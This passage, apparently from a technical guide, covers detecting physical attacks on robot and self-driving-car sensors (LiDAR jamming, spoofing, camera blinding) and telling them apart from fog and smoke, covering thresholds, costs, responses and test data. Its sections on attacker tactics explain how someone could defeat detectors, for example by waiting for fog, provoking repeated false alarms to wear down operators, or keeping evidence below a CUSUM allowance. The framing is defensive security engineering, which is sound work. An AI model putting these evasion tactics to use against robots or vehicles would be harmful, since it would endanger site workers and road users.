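Low precision alone doesn't make an alarm useless. Let p be the probability that an attack is under way, given all the evidence. Let C_false be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and C_miss the additional loss from not responding when there is one. Responding then costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and doing nothing costs p × C_miss. Responding is the cheaper choice when the first amount is smaller than the second, which means when

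p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The next section describes what these costs include. The amounts below are invented. The last two columns apply the rule to the robot's alarms, 21% of which are real in clear air and 0.13% in fog.

| Response | C_false | C_miss | Respond if p exceeds | Alarm in clear air | Alarm in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a minute | €1 | €2,000 | 0.05% | Respond | Respond |
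| Send a guard | €40 | €2,000 | 2% | Respond | Don't respond |
| Stop every robot on the site | €3,000 | €7,000 | 30% | Don't respond | Don't respond |

Slowing down after an alarm is worthwhile even in fog, where 759 of every 760 alarms are false. Over 1,000 hours, the false alarms in fog cost €360 in lost time, while slowing down prevents an average loss of €950. Sending a guard to the same alarms would prevent the same loss but cost €14,400. Each response has its own costs, so the robot needs three thresholds for one detector.

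An operator who knew only the average precision of 2.4% would wrongly send the guard to all 404 alarms, because 2.4% is just above the guard's threshold of 2%. The operator should instead apply the rule to the probability that each individual alarm is an attack, given the robot's information about the weather.

The rarity of attacks also makes errors in combining cues more serious. In the earlier example of an empty LiDAR sector, the likelihood ratio for attack against fog was 80 if the cues were independent and 16 if they overlapped. This robot meets 1,800 foggy windows for every attacked one. If fog and attacks were the only possible causes, a ratio of 80 would put the probability of an attack at 4.3%, which is high enough to send the guard, while a ratio of 16 would put it at 0.9%, which is too low.

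### How often do attacks happen?

There seems to be no public count of attacks on robots' cameras or LiDARs, so a builder has to look at related kinds of interference. The best records come from aviation. Aircraft in the International Air Transport Association (IATA) data programme recorded 57.1 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2025 (a provisional figure), up from 28.1 in 2021, according to IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026).

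Counting reports instead of recordings gives a much lower rate. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) lists 0.77 reported interference events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024. The recorded rate was 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, roughly 50 to 70 times as high. Neither number is the base rate of attacks, because the recordings include losses caused by solar storms, reflections from buildings and faulty television transmitters, and the reports omit events that nobody noticed or wrote down.

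The losses also cluster in hotspots, many of them near conflict zones, and the rate can change quickly. In a release about its annual safety report, IATA (2026) said that reported jamming incidents rose 67% and reported spoofing incidents rose 193% between 2023 and 2025. If the warehouse robot's base rate tripled, as spoofing reports nearly did, the same detector's precision would rise from 2.4% to 6.7%.

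Laser strikes on aircraft are a closer match for camera blinding. FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) lists 10,994 strikes that pilots reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration in 2025, 14% fewer than in 2024. The lasers threatened pilots' eyes rather than cameras, but the number shows that pointing a laser at a vehicle is a fairly common form of mischief.

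Interference with self-driving cars is often cruder. In San Francisco in 2024, a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped car and effectively disabled it (Griffith, *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*). In Denver, police link one man to about 30 incidents since September 2026 in which someone threw eggs at Waymo robotaxis (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). It is unclear whether the eggs hit any sensors, so these may not all be sensor attacks.

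An attack rate averaged over a whole country or fleet is a poor estimate for a single site. Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so one man's eggings of its cars in Denver amount very roughly to one for every 1.5 million miles. But the company has only a little over 100 cars in the city, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, so Denver had almost three incidents for every ten cars in about three months. If the man moved to another city, Denver's rate could fall to nearly zero.

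Without a measured rate, a builder can at least state the precision for several assumed ones. For the warehouse robot they would be:

| Attacked windows in 1,000 hours | Precision as built | Precision with the clear-air false-alarm rate in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 21% |
| 100 | 19% | 73% |

The operator can also calculate how common attacks must be to justify sending a guard to every alarm. In clear air, false alarms occur at a rate of 0.036 per hour, so responding to them costs €1.44 per hour. Because recall is 95%, responding to alarms prevents an average loss of €1,900 per attacked window. Sending a guard is therefore worthwhile if there is at least one attacked window in about 1,300 hours of clear air. In fog, false alarms cost €288 per hour, so there must be at least one attacked window every 6.6 hours.

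An operator who doesn't know whether attacks come monthly or yearly can probably still rule out one every seven hours of fog. It is harder to say whether attacks come every 1,300 hours in clear air, because that is nearly two months of continuous operation. Even 1,000 hours without an attack wouldn't settle it, because the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours.

### Separate thresholds for fog and clear air

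The most direct way to reduce false alarms in fog is to use a stricter threshold there. The improvement to 21% precision was based on the optimistic assumption that this would not reduce recall. Suppose the stricter threshold misses every attack in fog. If attacks are equally common in all weather, an average of only 0.5 attacked windows per 1,000 hours fall in fog, so overall recall drops from 95% to about 90%. That loss seems small compared with removing nine out of ten false alarms, but it depends on attackers not choosing the weather. An attacker who learns about the threshold will wait for fog, when the detector would miss every attack.

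*Weather Data Spoofing Attacks on Rain-Adaptive Millimeter-Wave Frequency Selection* (2026) simulates an attacker who sends fake weather reports to vehicles that choose a radio frequency according to the reported rain. The reports carry no proof of origin, so an attacker can report dry weather while it rains. The paper's detector compares the measured signal quality with the quality expected for the reported weather. Even with genuine reports, the signal is 0.5 to 1.1 decibels below the expected quality, depending on the rain. The detector uses a single threshold for all rain rates, set for 1% false alarms, so the threshold has to allow for the harmless shortfall in heavy rain.

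In rain of 10 millimetres per hour, the detector caught only 19% of the attacks, although they also did less damage there. The detector misses a second type of false report entirely. These results are probably a best case, because the simulator and the detector used the same model of rain.

A robot with weather-dependent thresholds has the same weakness if it estimates fog from the camera it is protecting, because a lamp can imitate haze. Two independent signs of fog or smoke, such as a fire panel and a humidity sensor, are harder to fake at the same time, though they won't help against a smoke machine.

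### Waiting for a second alarm, or adding up weak evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for computer networks: acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that include a waiting time. For the robot, the simplest version is to wait for two suspicious windows in a row, as Guo and colleagues' detector did with its tests.

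This leaves 180 of the 360 false alarms in fog if half of the suspicious windows there are followed by another. It would leave about 7 if false alarms were independent, but they aren't, because fog lasts from one window to the next.

Waiting for a second window also delays the alarm and lowers recall. A robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second covers another 15 metres during that window. If each of the ten attacks fits into a single window, the two-window rule misses all of them.

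A *cumulative sum test*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence that is too weak to justify an alarm in any single window:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the suspicion score of the latest window, k is an allowance for harmless variation, and the test raises an alarm when the sum S reaches a limit h. Suppose scores average 0 in clear air, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. A strong attack with scores of 2.5 adds 2 per window and triggers an alarm after 20 seconds. A weaker attack with scores of 1 adds 0.5 per window and takes 80 seconds. Fog that produces scores of 1 triggers an alarm just as quickly. An attacker who keeps the scores below 0.5 may never trigger one.

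Such tests can be slow to detect attacks. In *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026) used hourly data from 58 pedestrian counters in Melbourne and simulated attacks on five at a time. They set every method to the same false-alarm rate of 1.1% per attack-free hour. When attackers replayed old counts, CUSUM took a median of 43 hours to detect the attack and missed 15% of attacks within a week. When a false bias grew slowly over 30 days, it took 124 hours and missed 48%.

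The researchers' own system also checks whether the counts are consistent with each other, because pedestrians who enter a junction must also leave it. It detected the replayed counts after 15 hours, but failed to detect 26% of the slowly growing attacks within a week. Slow attacks are therefore a problem for more sophisticated methods too, at least on these data.

### Calibrating the threshold on recorded data

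*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold from recorded scores without assuming they follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. To limit false alarms to a rate α, the builder sorts n scores from attack-free moments from lowest to highest and uses the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. A new attack-free score will exceed this threshold with probability at most α, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

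A smaller α requires more data. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 recorded windows, or 28 hours. Setting a separate threshold for fog at that rate requires 28 hours of fog, more than half of all the fog in the 1,000-hour example. In practice, the robot needs more data than this because neighbouring windows resemble each other.

The same method can limit misses instead if the builder calibrates on scores from the events to be detected. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, did this for two public programs that look for fire and smoke in camera images. At the usual fixed threshold of 0.5, one program missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%.

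Sandireddy randomly split a test collection of 4,306 images into two halves, set the threshold on one half and measured errors on the other. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the share of missed images met each target of 10%, 5% and 1%. At the 5% target, the programs raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke, depending on the program and how it combined multiple detections in one image. At the 1% target, the false alarm rate was 6.7% to 21.9%. Some of the missed images had a score of zero, so the programs would have missed them at any useful threshold.

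The programs met the overall target of 95% detection but fell short on images that showed smoke without fire, finding only 91.8% and 91.4% of them. They found over 99% of the images that showed both, which kept the average on target. An early warning system should be better at detecting smoke alone, because thin smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

Sandireddy plans to calibrate a separate threshold for each category. But the system would have to know an image's category before it could choose the threshold, and if it already knew that an image showed only smoke, it would not need a smoke detector. Without that knowledge, it would have to use the threshold for the hardest category on every image and accept more false alarms. Separate thresholds for each type of attack have the same problem. Separate thresholds for harmless conditions are easier to use, because the robot can sometimes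 learn from another source that it is in fog.

These fire detectors made mistakes similar to those of attack detectors. Their highest-scoring false alarms included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp.

Conditions also change after calibration. In the Melbourne study, a threshold calibrated for a 1% false-alarm rate produced 2.4% over the following two years. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues reached 1.1% with an adaptive threshold that rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each hour without one.

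They also replayed the pandemic period, when pedestrian counts fell by a factor of about ten with no attacker involved. In the first month, the fixed threshold flagged 68% of all hours and the adaptive one 42%. The adaptive threshold recovered in 19 days, compared with 88 for the fixed one. However, the adaptive threshold becomes more tolerant after every alarm, so it would probably also adjust to a real attack that lasted for weeks.

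### Letting the detector answer "unknown cause"

Besides "attack" and "no attack", a detector can report that something is wrong with the data but the cause is unknown. In the cost table, this third answer fits every case in which the probability of an attack is high enough to slow the robot but too low to send a guard. The robot would slow down and save its data, and nobody would have to go and check on it.

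If the warehouse robot reported an unknown cause for its 360 fog alarms in 1,000 hours, it would still raise 43 attack alarms, about 9 of them real. An attack that looks like fog would then slow the robot without alerting the guard, although someone reviewing the logs later might still find a pattern.

The third answer, "unknown cause", can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that always gives this answer raises no false attack alarms but misses every attack. A fair evaluation has to count attacks that receive this answer as missed when calculating the attack alarm's recall, and report how often the detector gives the answer in each kind of weather.

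## What a false attack alarm costs and how the robot should respond

Whether a robot should act on an alarm depends partly on how much harm a needless response would do. A false alarm that slows a warehouse robot for a minute does almost no harm, but one that stops it in front of a fire exit could lead to a death by blocking someone's escape.

There seem to be no public records of the consequences of false attack alarms, but there are records of self-driving cars braking and stopping needlessly. None of the incidents below involved an attack alarm, though they help in estimating the consequences if a false one triggered the same behavior.

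### Needless braking and stopping

*Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a four-year investigation by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, into Teslas that braked for no visible reason. The investigation covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and NHTSA identified no collisions. It cited the low demonstrated hazard in closing the investigation but did not rule out a defect.

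Needless braking had more serious consequences for the robotaxi company Cruise. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that hard braking by Cruise's cars caused several rear-end collisions, which led to a federal investigation and a software recall. One possible reason for the difference is that a Tesla driver can cancel the braking almost at once.

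The same document describes an even closer parallel to a false attack alarm. In October 2021, a self-check in a Pony.ai test car wrongly flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. The false alarm caused damage because the shutdown left a moving car with nothing controlling it.

Stopping is safer than that, but a stopped vehicle can block others. InsideEVs' *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* reports an older incident in which the cars blocked a San Francisco street for several minutes, until the fog cleared. An attack detector that raises false alarms in fog could stop a whole fleet in the same way.

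The best figures come from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for the answer. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including stops caused by ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

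The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) lists 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a robotaxi. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably counts stops, not vehicles, since there were only 829 cars.

Most of these stops had minor consequences and a few had very serious ones, so an average across all stops is misleading. The builder of a warehouse robot should assess the consequences of a stop in an empty bay separately from those of a stop in a doorway or an escape route.

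Data on these stops should improve. CPUC, the California regulator that received Waymo's filing, notes that companies previously did not have to report them in detail. Under the state's April 2026 rules, they must also report how long an immobilised car blocked a lane, whether it obstructed an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once.

### When alarms outrun the operators

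Waymo's remote staff usually answered promptly, but at about 5 p.m. the requests began to come in faster than they could answer, and less than an hour later the company suspended its service. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts but failed when many cars needed help at the same time.

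Fog would do the same to an attack detector. Ten robots like the one in the previous section's example would raise 72 false alarms per hour of fog. An operator who needs two minutes for each would clear 30 in the first hour, leaving a backlog of 42, so a new alarm would then wait 84 minutes. In clear air the same ten robots raise one false alarm about every three hours, so a trial in good weather would not reveal the problem.

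The backlog also delays other work. San Francisco told the regulator that its emergency dispatchers faced long waits and slow responses during the power cut. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted in a comment that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A queue that treats each robot separately would not account for this blocking.

None of this shows that operators lose trust in alarms, which Axelsson expected them to do. An overloaded operator can miss a real attack even while trusting every alarm.

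Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. A warehouse could likewise treat simultaneous alarms from one hall as a single incident and check the fire panel first. It should still keep each robot's data, in case one of the alarms is real.

### Discarding a healthy sensor

A false alarm can also make a robot ignore a sensor that works. This is especially harmful in smoke, when few sensors still work well. In the *AF-RLIO* smoke run, for example, the robot needed its radar to keep track of its position, so a false alarm that removed the radar could have left it lost.

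Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, measured this cost for drones. Their system, DeLorean, which they first posted in 2022, adds a second check between the alarm and the response:

1. An existing detector raises an alarm when the drone's predicted and estimated movements differ too much.
2. DeLorean checks how much each quantity, such as height or speed, has changed between recent time steps. It blames a sensor only if the change exceeds a limit twice within four consecutive steps. The limit is the median change in attack-free flights plus three standard deviations.
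3. It replaces the blamed sensor's readings with estimates from stored data and a model of the drone's motion. The other sensors stay in use.

Dash and colleagues flew 20 attack-free missions with each method in a simulated wind of 15 kilometres per hour to provoke false alarms. The other three methods flag a sensor as attacked whenever a single difference exceeds a threshold. Two adapt earlier attack detectors, and the third uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard way of combining sensor readings with a motion model. The last column comes from separate simulated missions with attacks on one to four types of sensor.

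| Method | Attack-free missions with a false diagnosis | Attacked sensors correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Savior | 20% | 60% |
| PID-Piper | 15% | 56% |
| Extended Kalman filter | 20% | 62.5% |
| DeLorean | 5% | 95% |

Needless recovery delayed missions by more than 10% on average with the rival methods, and by about 1% with DeLorean.

With 20 missions per method, 20% is four missions and 5% is one. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Dash and colleagues also report false-diagnosis rates of 2% to 6% on four real vehicles, which makes the 5% figure more believable.

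They then compared DeLorean with a method that discards every sensor after an alarm. When an attack affected only one type of sensor, discarding every sensor lengthened missions by 14.5%, and 90% of missions succeeded. DeLorean lengthened missions by 2.4%, and all of them succeeded. In a test where two sensor types were attacked, a real drone that discarded every sensor climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from its target. When an attack affected all five types, the two methods performed identically.

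The experiment used satellite positioning, gyroscopes, accelerometers, magnetometers and barometers, but no camera or LiDAR, and the researchers added the false readings in software. Wind is also a benign cause that is easier to handle than smoke. DeLorean can ignore a gust because the error soon passes, but smoke can spoil LiDAR data for minutes, so the error would last through all four steps. Dash and colleagues expect the detector and the diagnosis to fail together only rarely, but in smoke they could easily fail together because both would respond to the same bad data.

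Nagata and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a defence against false walls that includes recovery for LiDAR. They did not test it in smoke, so the cost of a false alarm in a smoky aisle remains unmeasured.

### When an attack passes for weather

If a robot mistakes jamming for smoke, it may still slow down and switch to radar, which limits the immediate harm. But slowing down only helps if some sensor still detects the obstacle. In Sato and colleagues' jamming test, the vehicle hit an inflatable car at barely more than walking speed.

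A missed attack also causes losses later. Nobody looks for the attacker, who can try again on the next robot. The robot may overwrite its recording of the attack. If the attack adds false objects or walls, the robot may go on using them, because blaming the weather gives it no reason to reject a clear, well-shaped return. The maintenance team may replace a healthy sensor.

Waymo's cars have recently made opposite errors in floods, though no attack was involved. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes cars that drove onto flooded roads in May. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles that month. In November, its cars instead stopped at flooded streets, blocked intersections, and forced another pause in service. It is unclear whether the software changes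 made the cars more cautious, but a builder who corrects only the latest error can easily cause the opposite one.

### How attackers exploit the response

An attacker may want the alarm to go off. If every alarm stops the robot, a few seconds of interference can hold up a delivery for ten minutes. Activists in California used a simple version of this tactic in 2023, when they immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They didn't need to defeat the cars' safety software, because its normal response was to stop the car.

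How the robot responds to an alarm determines how much an attacker gains by provoking one. Suppose an attacker provokes six alarms a day. The robot loses an hour of work if it stops for ten minutes each time, but only the equivalent of three minutes if it halves its speed for one minute each time. Sending robots down another aisle also needs care, because the attacker may want them there.

An attacker can also use repeated alarms to prepare for a real attack. After a week of alarms with no visible cause, a tired operator may raise the threshold or switch the detector off. If the threshold is adaptive, like the one in the Melbourne study, the attacker could loosen it beforehand with harmless provocations.

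A robot that ignores alarms in fog can miss real attacks, because an attacker can wait for fog or bring a smoke machine. Dash and colleagues assumed that attackers cannot control the environment, but someone building a warehouse robot can't rely on that assumption.

Some rules make both tactics less rewarding:

- Repeated alarms at one place should trigger a review of that place, including its video, rather than a looser threshold.
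- An operator who silences the detector should have to give a reason, and the silence should end automatically.
- Fog may raise the threshold for sending a guard, but not for slowing down or saving data.
- A stopped robot should first try to clear doors and escape routes.

### A safety layer that ignores the cause

A robot can avoid some collisions without knowing why its perception failed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a simple safety layer alongside a self-driving car's ordinary software. The ordinary software uses neural networks to recognise objects and plan the route. The safety layer uses only the geometry of the LiDAR points to separate obstacles from the ground, so engineers can calculate which obstacles it must detect at each distance.

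The safety layer checks whether the ordinary software has also found each obstacle. If an obstacle is missing and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. It also limits the car's speed to

v = √((a·L)² + 2·a·D) − a·L

where a is the braking deceleration, L the delay before braking starts, and D the distance available for stopping. For the simulated car, this gave 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres.

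Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle, using eight starting speeds and ten distances. In a third of them, they deleted the vehicle from the ordinary software's list of objects. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which the car braked fully from the start. Above it, runs with the safety layer had more collisions than the full-braking runs.

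The geometric method was also tested on 16 recorded scenes, all in clear weather. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic check marked 163 as missed. Manual inspection attributed all 163 to inaccurate labels or to objects that the method had found but split in two.

The guarantee holds only if every LiDAR pulse that hits a solid obstacle within range produces a usable return. Smoke, dust and fog break this condition. Bansal and colleagues allow for them by cutting the assumed range to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. That rule is probably too pessimistic, since it ignores how echoes weaken with distance even in clear air. By the formula in the LiDAR section, a 100-metre range falls to 43 metres in a fairly dense fog. With either rule, the robot first has to detect the smoke and estimate how far away it can still see obstacles.

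The guarantee also excludes LiDAR spoofing. If an attacker erases a pallet from the scan, the safety layer misses it too. If an attacker adds a false pallet, the ordinary software may correctly ignore it while the safety layer brakes. Using a radar or a second LiDAR for the safety layer would reduce its dependence on the spoofed scan, although Bansal and colleagues left combining sensors for later work.

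Braking is also the safety layer's only response to a missed obstacle. The layer cannot steer around the obstacle, so the mission stops until the ordinary software recovers. A robot needs gentler responses to try before braking and more specific ones to use afterwards.

### A ladder of responses

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most disruptive. The first four are appropriate whether the cause is smoke, a fault or an attack, but the others require evidence about the cause.

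| Step | What the robot or site does | Evidence needed | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can reliably check | Bad or missing data | When the data recover |
| Widen margins | Keeps farther from people and racks, and treats missing returns as unknown space | Bad or missing data | When the data recover |
| Rely on unaffected sensors | Gives the bad readings less weight but keeps checking them | Disagreement that a third source helps to settle | Gradually, as agreement returns |
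| Save a recording | Keeps raw data from before and during the incident | Any incident | After a fixed period |
| Quarantine a sensor | Ignores the sensor, or part of its view, even when its data look good | A trace that smoke, dirt and known faults rarely leave | After a set time and fresh checks |
| Leave the area | Moves out of the suspected attacker's line of sight | A disturbance with a fixed source outside the robot | When the robot reaches a safe place |
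| Alert security | Reports the place, direction and reason | A probability of attack that justifies a guard's visit | When the guard reports back |
| Preserve evidence | Locks the recording, saves site video and keeps the sensor for inspection | The same as for alerting security, or an unexplained collision | When investigators release it |

Quarantining sensor data requires more evidence than reducing its weight, because degraded data can still be useful. If smoke removes most of a scan, many of the remaining points may still mark real shelves, and the robot should use them with care. Under spoofing, the clearest points may be the false ones. A robot that mistakes smoke for spoofing discards good information, and it keeps false information if it makes the opposite mistake.

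A robot can record data routinely, but preserving evidence should require suspicion of an attack because it uses staff time and may take the robot out of service. UN Regulation 155 already requires road vehicles to provide data for analysing attacks afterwards.

Calling a person can help at any step, but the robot must have something safe to do while it waits. During the power cut, some of Waymo's cars sat at intersections until staff replied. A warehouse robot could wait ten seconds for an answer, then move slowly to the nearest free bay if its remaining sensors allow it.

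### Smoke in the aisle

Suppose the warehouse robot normally travels at 1.5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared and reacts after 0.3 seconds. It also carries a radar. Smoke from a burning battery drifts into its aisle. Distant LiDAR returns vanish first, weak points appear near the sensor, and contrast in the camera image falls with distance. The thermal camera still shows the aisle clearly.

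The robot can slow down before it identifies the cause. To set its speed limit, it subtracts a 1-metre safety margin from the distance it can check and uses the result as D in the formula above. When it can check 2 metres, D is 1 metre and the limit is 1.1 metres per second. When it can check only 1.5 metres, the limit is 0.7 metres per second.

The robot works out its position from radar and wheel sensors, and uses the thermal camera to look for people. A flame may resemble a lamp planted by an attacker, but quarantining the thermal camera now could make the robot miss a person. The robot saves its data and checks the fire panel, which indicates smoke. It moves to a bay away from the escape route, and the site's fire procedure then applies.

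The robot sends no attack alarm, because the sensors disagree as they would in smoke. As the air clears, the robot gives the LiDAR more weight again. If a saboteur produced the smoke, the robot's behaviour would still have been right, and the security team could change the label later after reviewing video.

### A jammer in the aisle

On another day, the air is clear, but a 30-degree sector of the LiDAR scan fills with near-random points. The shelves there disappear from the scan, although the camera shows them sharply. The robot first responds as it would in smoke. It slows down, treats the sector as unknown space, and relies on its camera and radar there.

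The robot then looks for the cause. When the robot turns slightly, the disturbance stays in the same compass direction, so dirt on the sensor window is unlikely. The fire panel shows no alarm, and the fleet log shows no other robot's LiDAR facing it. The disturbance continues into the next ten-second interval. No single cue proves an attack, but together they make one likely enough to justify sending a guard.

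The robot quarantines only the affected sector and keeps using the other 92% of its view. It backs behind a shelf, using sensors that still have a clear view of the route. If the disturbance stops there, the source was probably outside the robot and in direct line of sight. Security receives the robot's position and the direction of the source, and the site saves its video. Other robots avoid the aisle for a few minutes but continue working elsewhere.

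If the guard finds a contractor's laser scanner, the false alarm has caused a visit and a short detour. The site can add the scanner to its list of known sources and lift the quarantine once the LiDAR matches the map again. The site shouldn't make the detector ignore that direction permanently, because an attacker could later stand in the same place.

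## Testing a detector and reading published results

A robot can respond differently to smoke and to a jammer only if its detector can tell them apart. Many published tests can't show whether a detector can do this, because their attack data and attack-free data both come from clear air.

### Four kinds of test data

Testing whether a detector can tell an attack from fog, smoke or glare requires recordings with and without an attack, in both clear and degraded conditions. The invented results below compare two detectors on 100 ten-second windows from each of these four combinations. Detector A raises an attack alarm whenever a LiDAR scan looks unusual for any reason. Detector B looks for traces of an attack that fog doesn't leave.

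| Windows (100 of each) | Alarms from A | Alarms from B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, no attack | 0 | 0 |
| Clear air, attack | 100 | 90 |
| Fog, no attack | 100 | 5 |
| Fog, attack | 100 | 70 |

If the test used only clear air, detector A would have perfect recall and no false alarms, and detector B would look worse. But A can't distinguish an attack from fog. In fog, its recall and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so a guard can't tell from an alarm whether there is an attack.

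Staging attacks in clear air and collecting attack-free data in fog would be no better, because a detector that raised an alarm whenever the air was clear would score perfectly. Any other difference between the attack and attack-free recordings can cause the same problem. If every attack took place in one car park, a neural network may learn to recognise the car park rather than the attack.

The best protection is to record matched pairs that differ only in the attack. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) did this in simulation to test software that removes the false LiDAR objects a roadside mirror creates. It repeated 27 drives with the mirror's reflection switched off, so any point the software removed in those drives was a mistake.

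The builder needs these four kinds of data for each sensor and each severity, so the number of combinations grows quickly. For one sensor, clear air plus fog, smoke and glare at three severities makes ten conditions. Testing each condition with no attack and with four types of attack gives 50 combinations, or 1,000 runs at 20 runs each. The builder can do fewer runs where a condition barely affects the sensor, as with glare and LiDAR, and more where a condition most resembles an attack. The degraded conditions should also include hardware faults.

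### Where the data come from

No single source covers all of this well.

| Source | What it can supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings in natural weather | Degraded, no attack | Nobody controls the severity, and dense smoke is rare |
| Artificial fog or smoke | Degraded, with or without an attack | Short distances and few kinds of object |
| Simulator | All combinations | Contains only the physics that someone programmed |
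| Injected faults | Faulty or degraded, no attack | Imitates symptoms, not causes |
| Recorded attacks | Mostly clear air with an attack | Few recordings, often from one site |
| Attacks added to recordings | Attacks in any recorded condition | Traces of the real attack may be missing or wrong |

*Fog-FWL* (2026) is a recent dataset that uses artificial fog. It contains 7,527 real LiDAR frames with full waveforms, labelled by how much the fog weakened the signal, and 12,000 simulated frames. The real frames show only nearby vehicles. The dataset is meant for recovering objects hidden by fog, so it could supply attack-free test data but not examples of attacks.

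The opposite gap appears in *ATLAS*, for which Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) added simulated attacks to real driving data. The collection has more than 460,000 LiDAR scans from twelve attacked versions of 195 drives. They point out that existing robustness tests mostly cover weather, noise and missing beams, and largely ignore attacks. *ATLAS* tests whether attacks fool object-detection software, not whether they set off an attack alarm. Clean and attacked blocks of 3.2 seconds alternate, so attacks fill nearly half of each drive. A detector's precision measured on these data would therefore be far higher than at a real site.

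Simulated attacks can make a test too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues imitate jamming by deleting 90% to 100% of the points in part of the scan, but real jamming also fills that part with near-random points, which are its clearest sign. Their false cars almost always hide whatever is behind them, while false objects in real attacks often leave the background visible. A detector that looks for near-random points or a visible background could therefore do worse on these data than against a real attacker.

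Software that adds fog to a finished scan can get the brightness of an added attack wrong, because an attacker's light crosses the fog only once, while the LiDAR's own light crosses it twice. In the fog of the earlier examples, 37% of the light from an attacker 50 metres away reaches the LiDAR, compared with 13.5% for the echo from a wall at the same distance. Fog therefore weakens the true echo more than the attack. The software usually calculates the loss from each point's reported distance, so it would keep 67% of the brightness of a false point at 10 metres, even if the light came from 50 metres away and should keep only 37%. The calculation is correct for mirror phantoms, because their light does travel the reported distance and back.

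Simulators differ in what they leave out. CARLA, a common driving simulator, produces no mirror reflections in its LiDAR data, so Bouferroum and colleagues added a second, virtual LiDAR at the mirror image of the first and set the brightness of the reflections from real measurements. When they compared a simulated phantom with a real one indoors, the real points lay a median of 6 centimetres from the nearest simulated ones. This is good evidence for the simulation's geometry, but not for its brightness values or its behaviour in fog.

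A builder can simulate faults with the toolkit by Possenti and colleagues, which has 41 routines for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar, each with four severities. It can inject a fault in bursts of consecutive frames, and it labels every frame with the cause, the affected part and the severity. According to their comparison, earlier tools covered fewer sensors or tested the driving software as a whole. One of them, CarFASE, simulates attacks as well as faults, but its demonstration used only brightness changes and speckled noise.

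When testing a detector that compares sensors, the tester should set the simulated fog for the camera and the LiDAR from the same visibility in metres. If the tester instead adds "moderate" fog to both the camera image and the LiDAR scan, the two settings may correspond to different extinction coefficients. The sensors would then disagree in a way that real fog never causes, and the detector might correctly flag the mismatch.

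A brief search found no public dataset that combines real attacks on a camera, thermal camera or LiDAR with real smoke, fog or glare. Capraru and colleagues came fairly close with tests on a real wet road, but they added the false cars in software. Until someone publishes such data, builders have to record their own. A lamp, mirror or heater beside an aisle can stand in for the simpler attacks. Builders can record each object with a smoke generator on and off, then repeat both runs with the object removed.

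### Altered stop signs in simulated fog

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, from the US standards institute NIST, comes closest to a crossed test for cameras. In its simulations, a car approached a stop sign at 48 kilometres per hour while five object-detection programs looked for the sign. Their average confidence had to reach 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance on a dry road.

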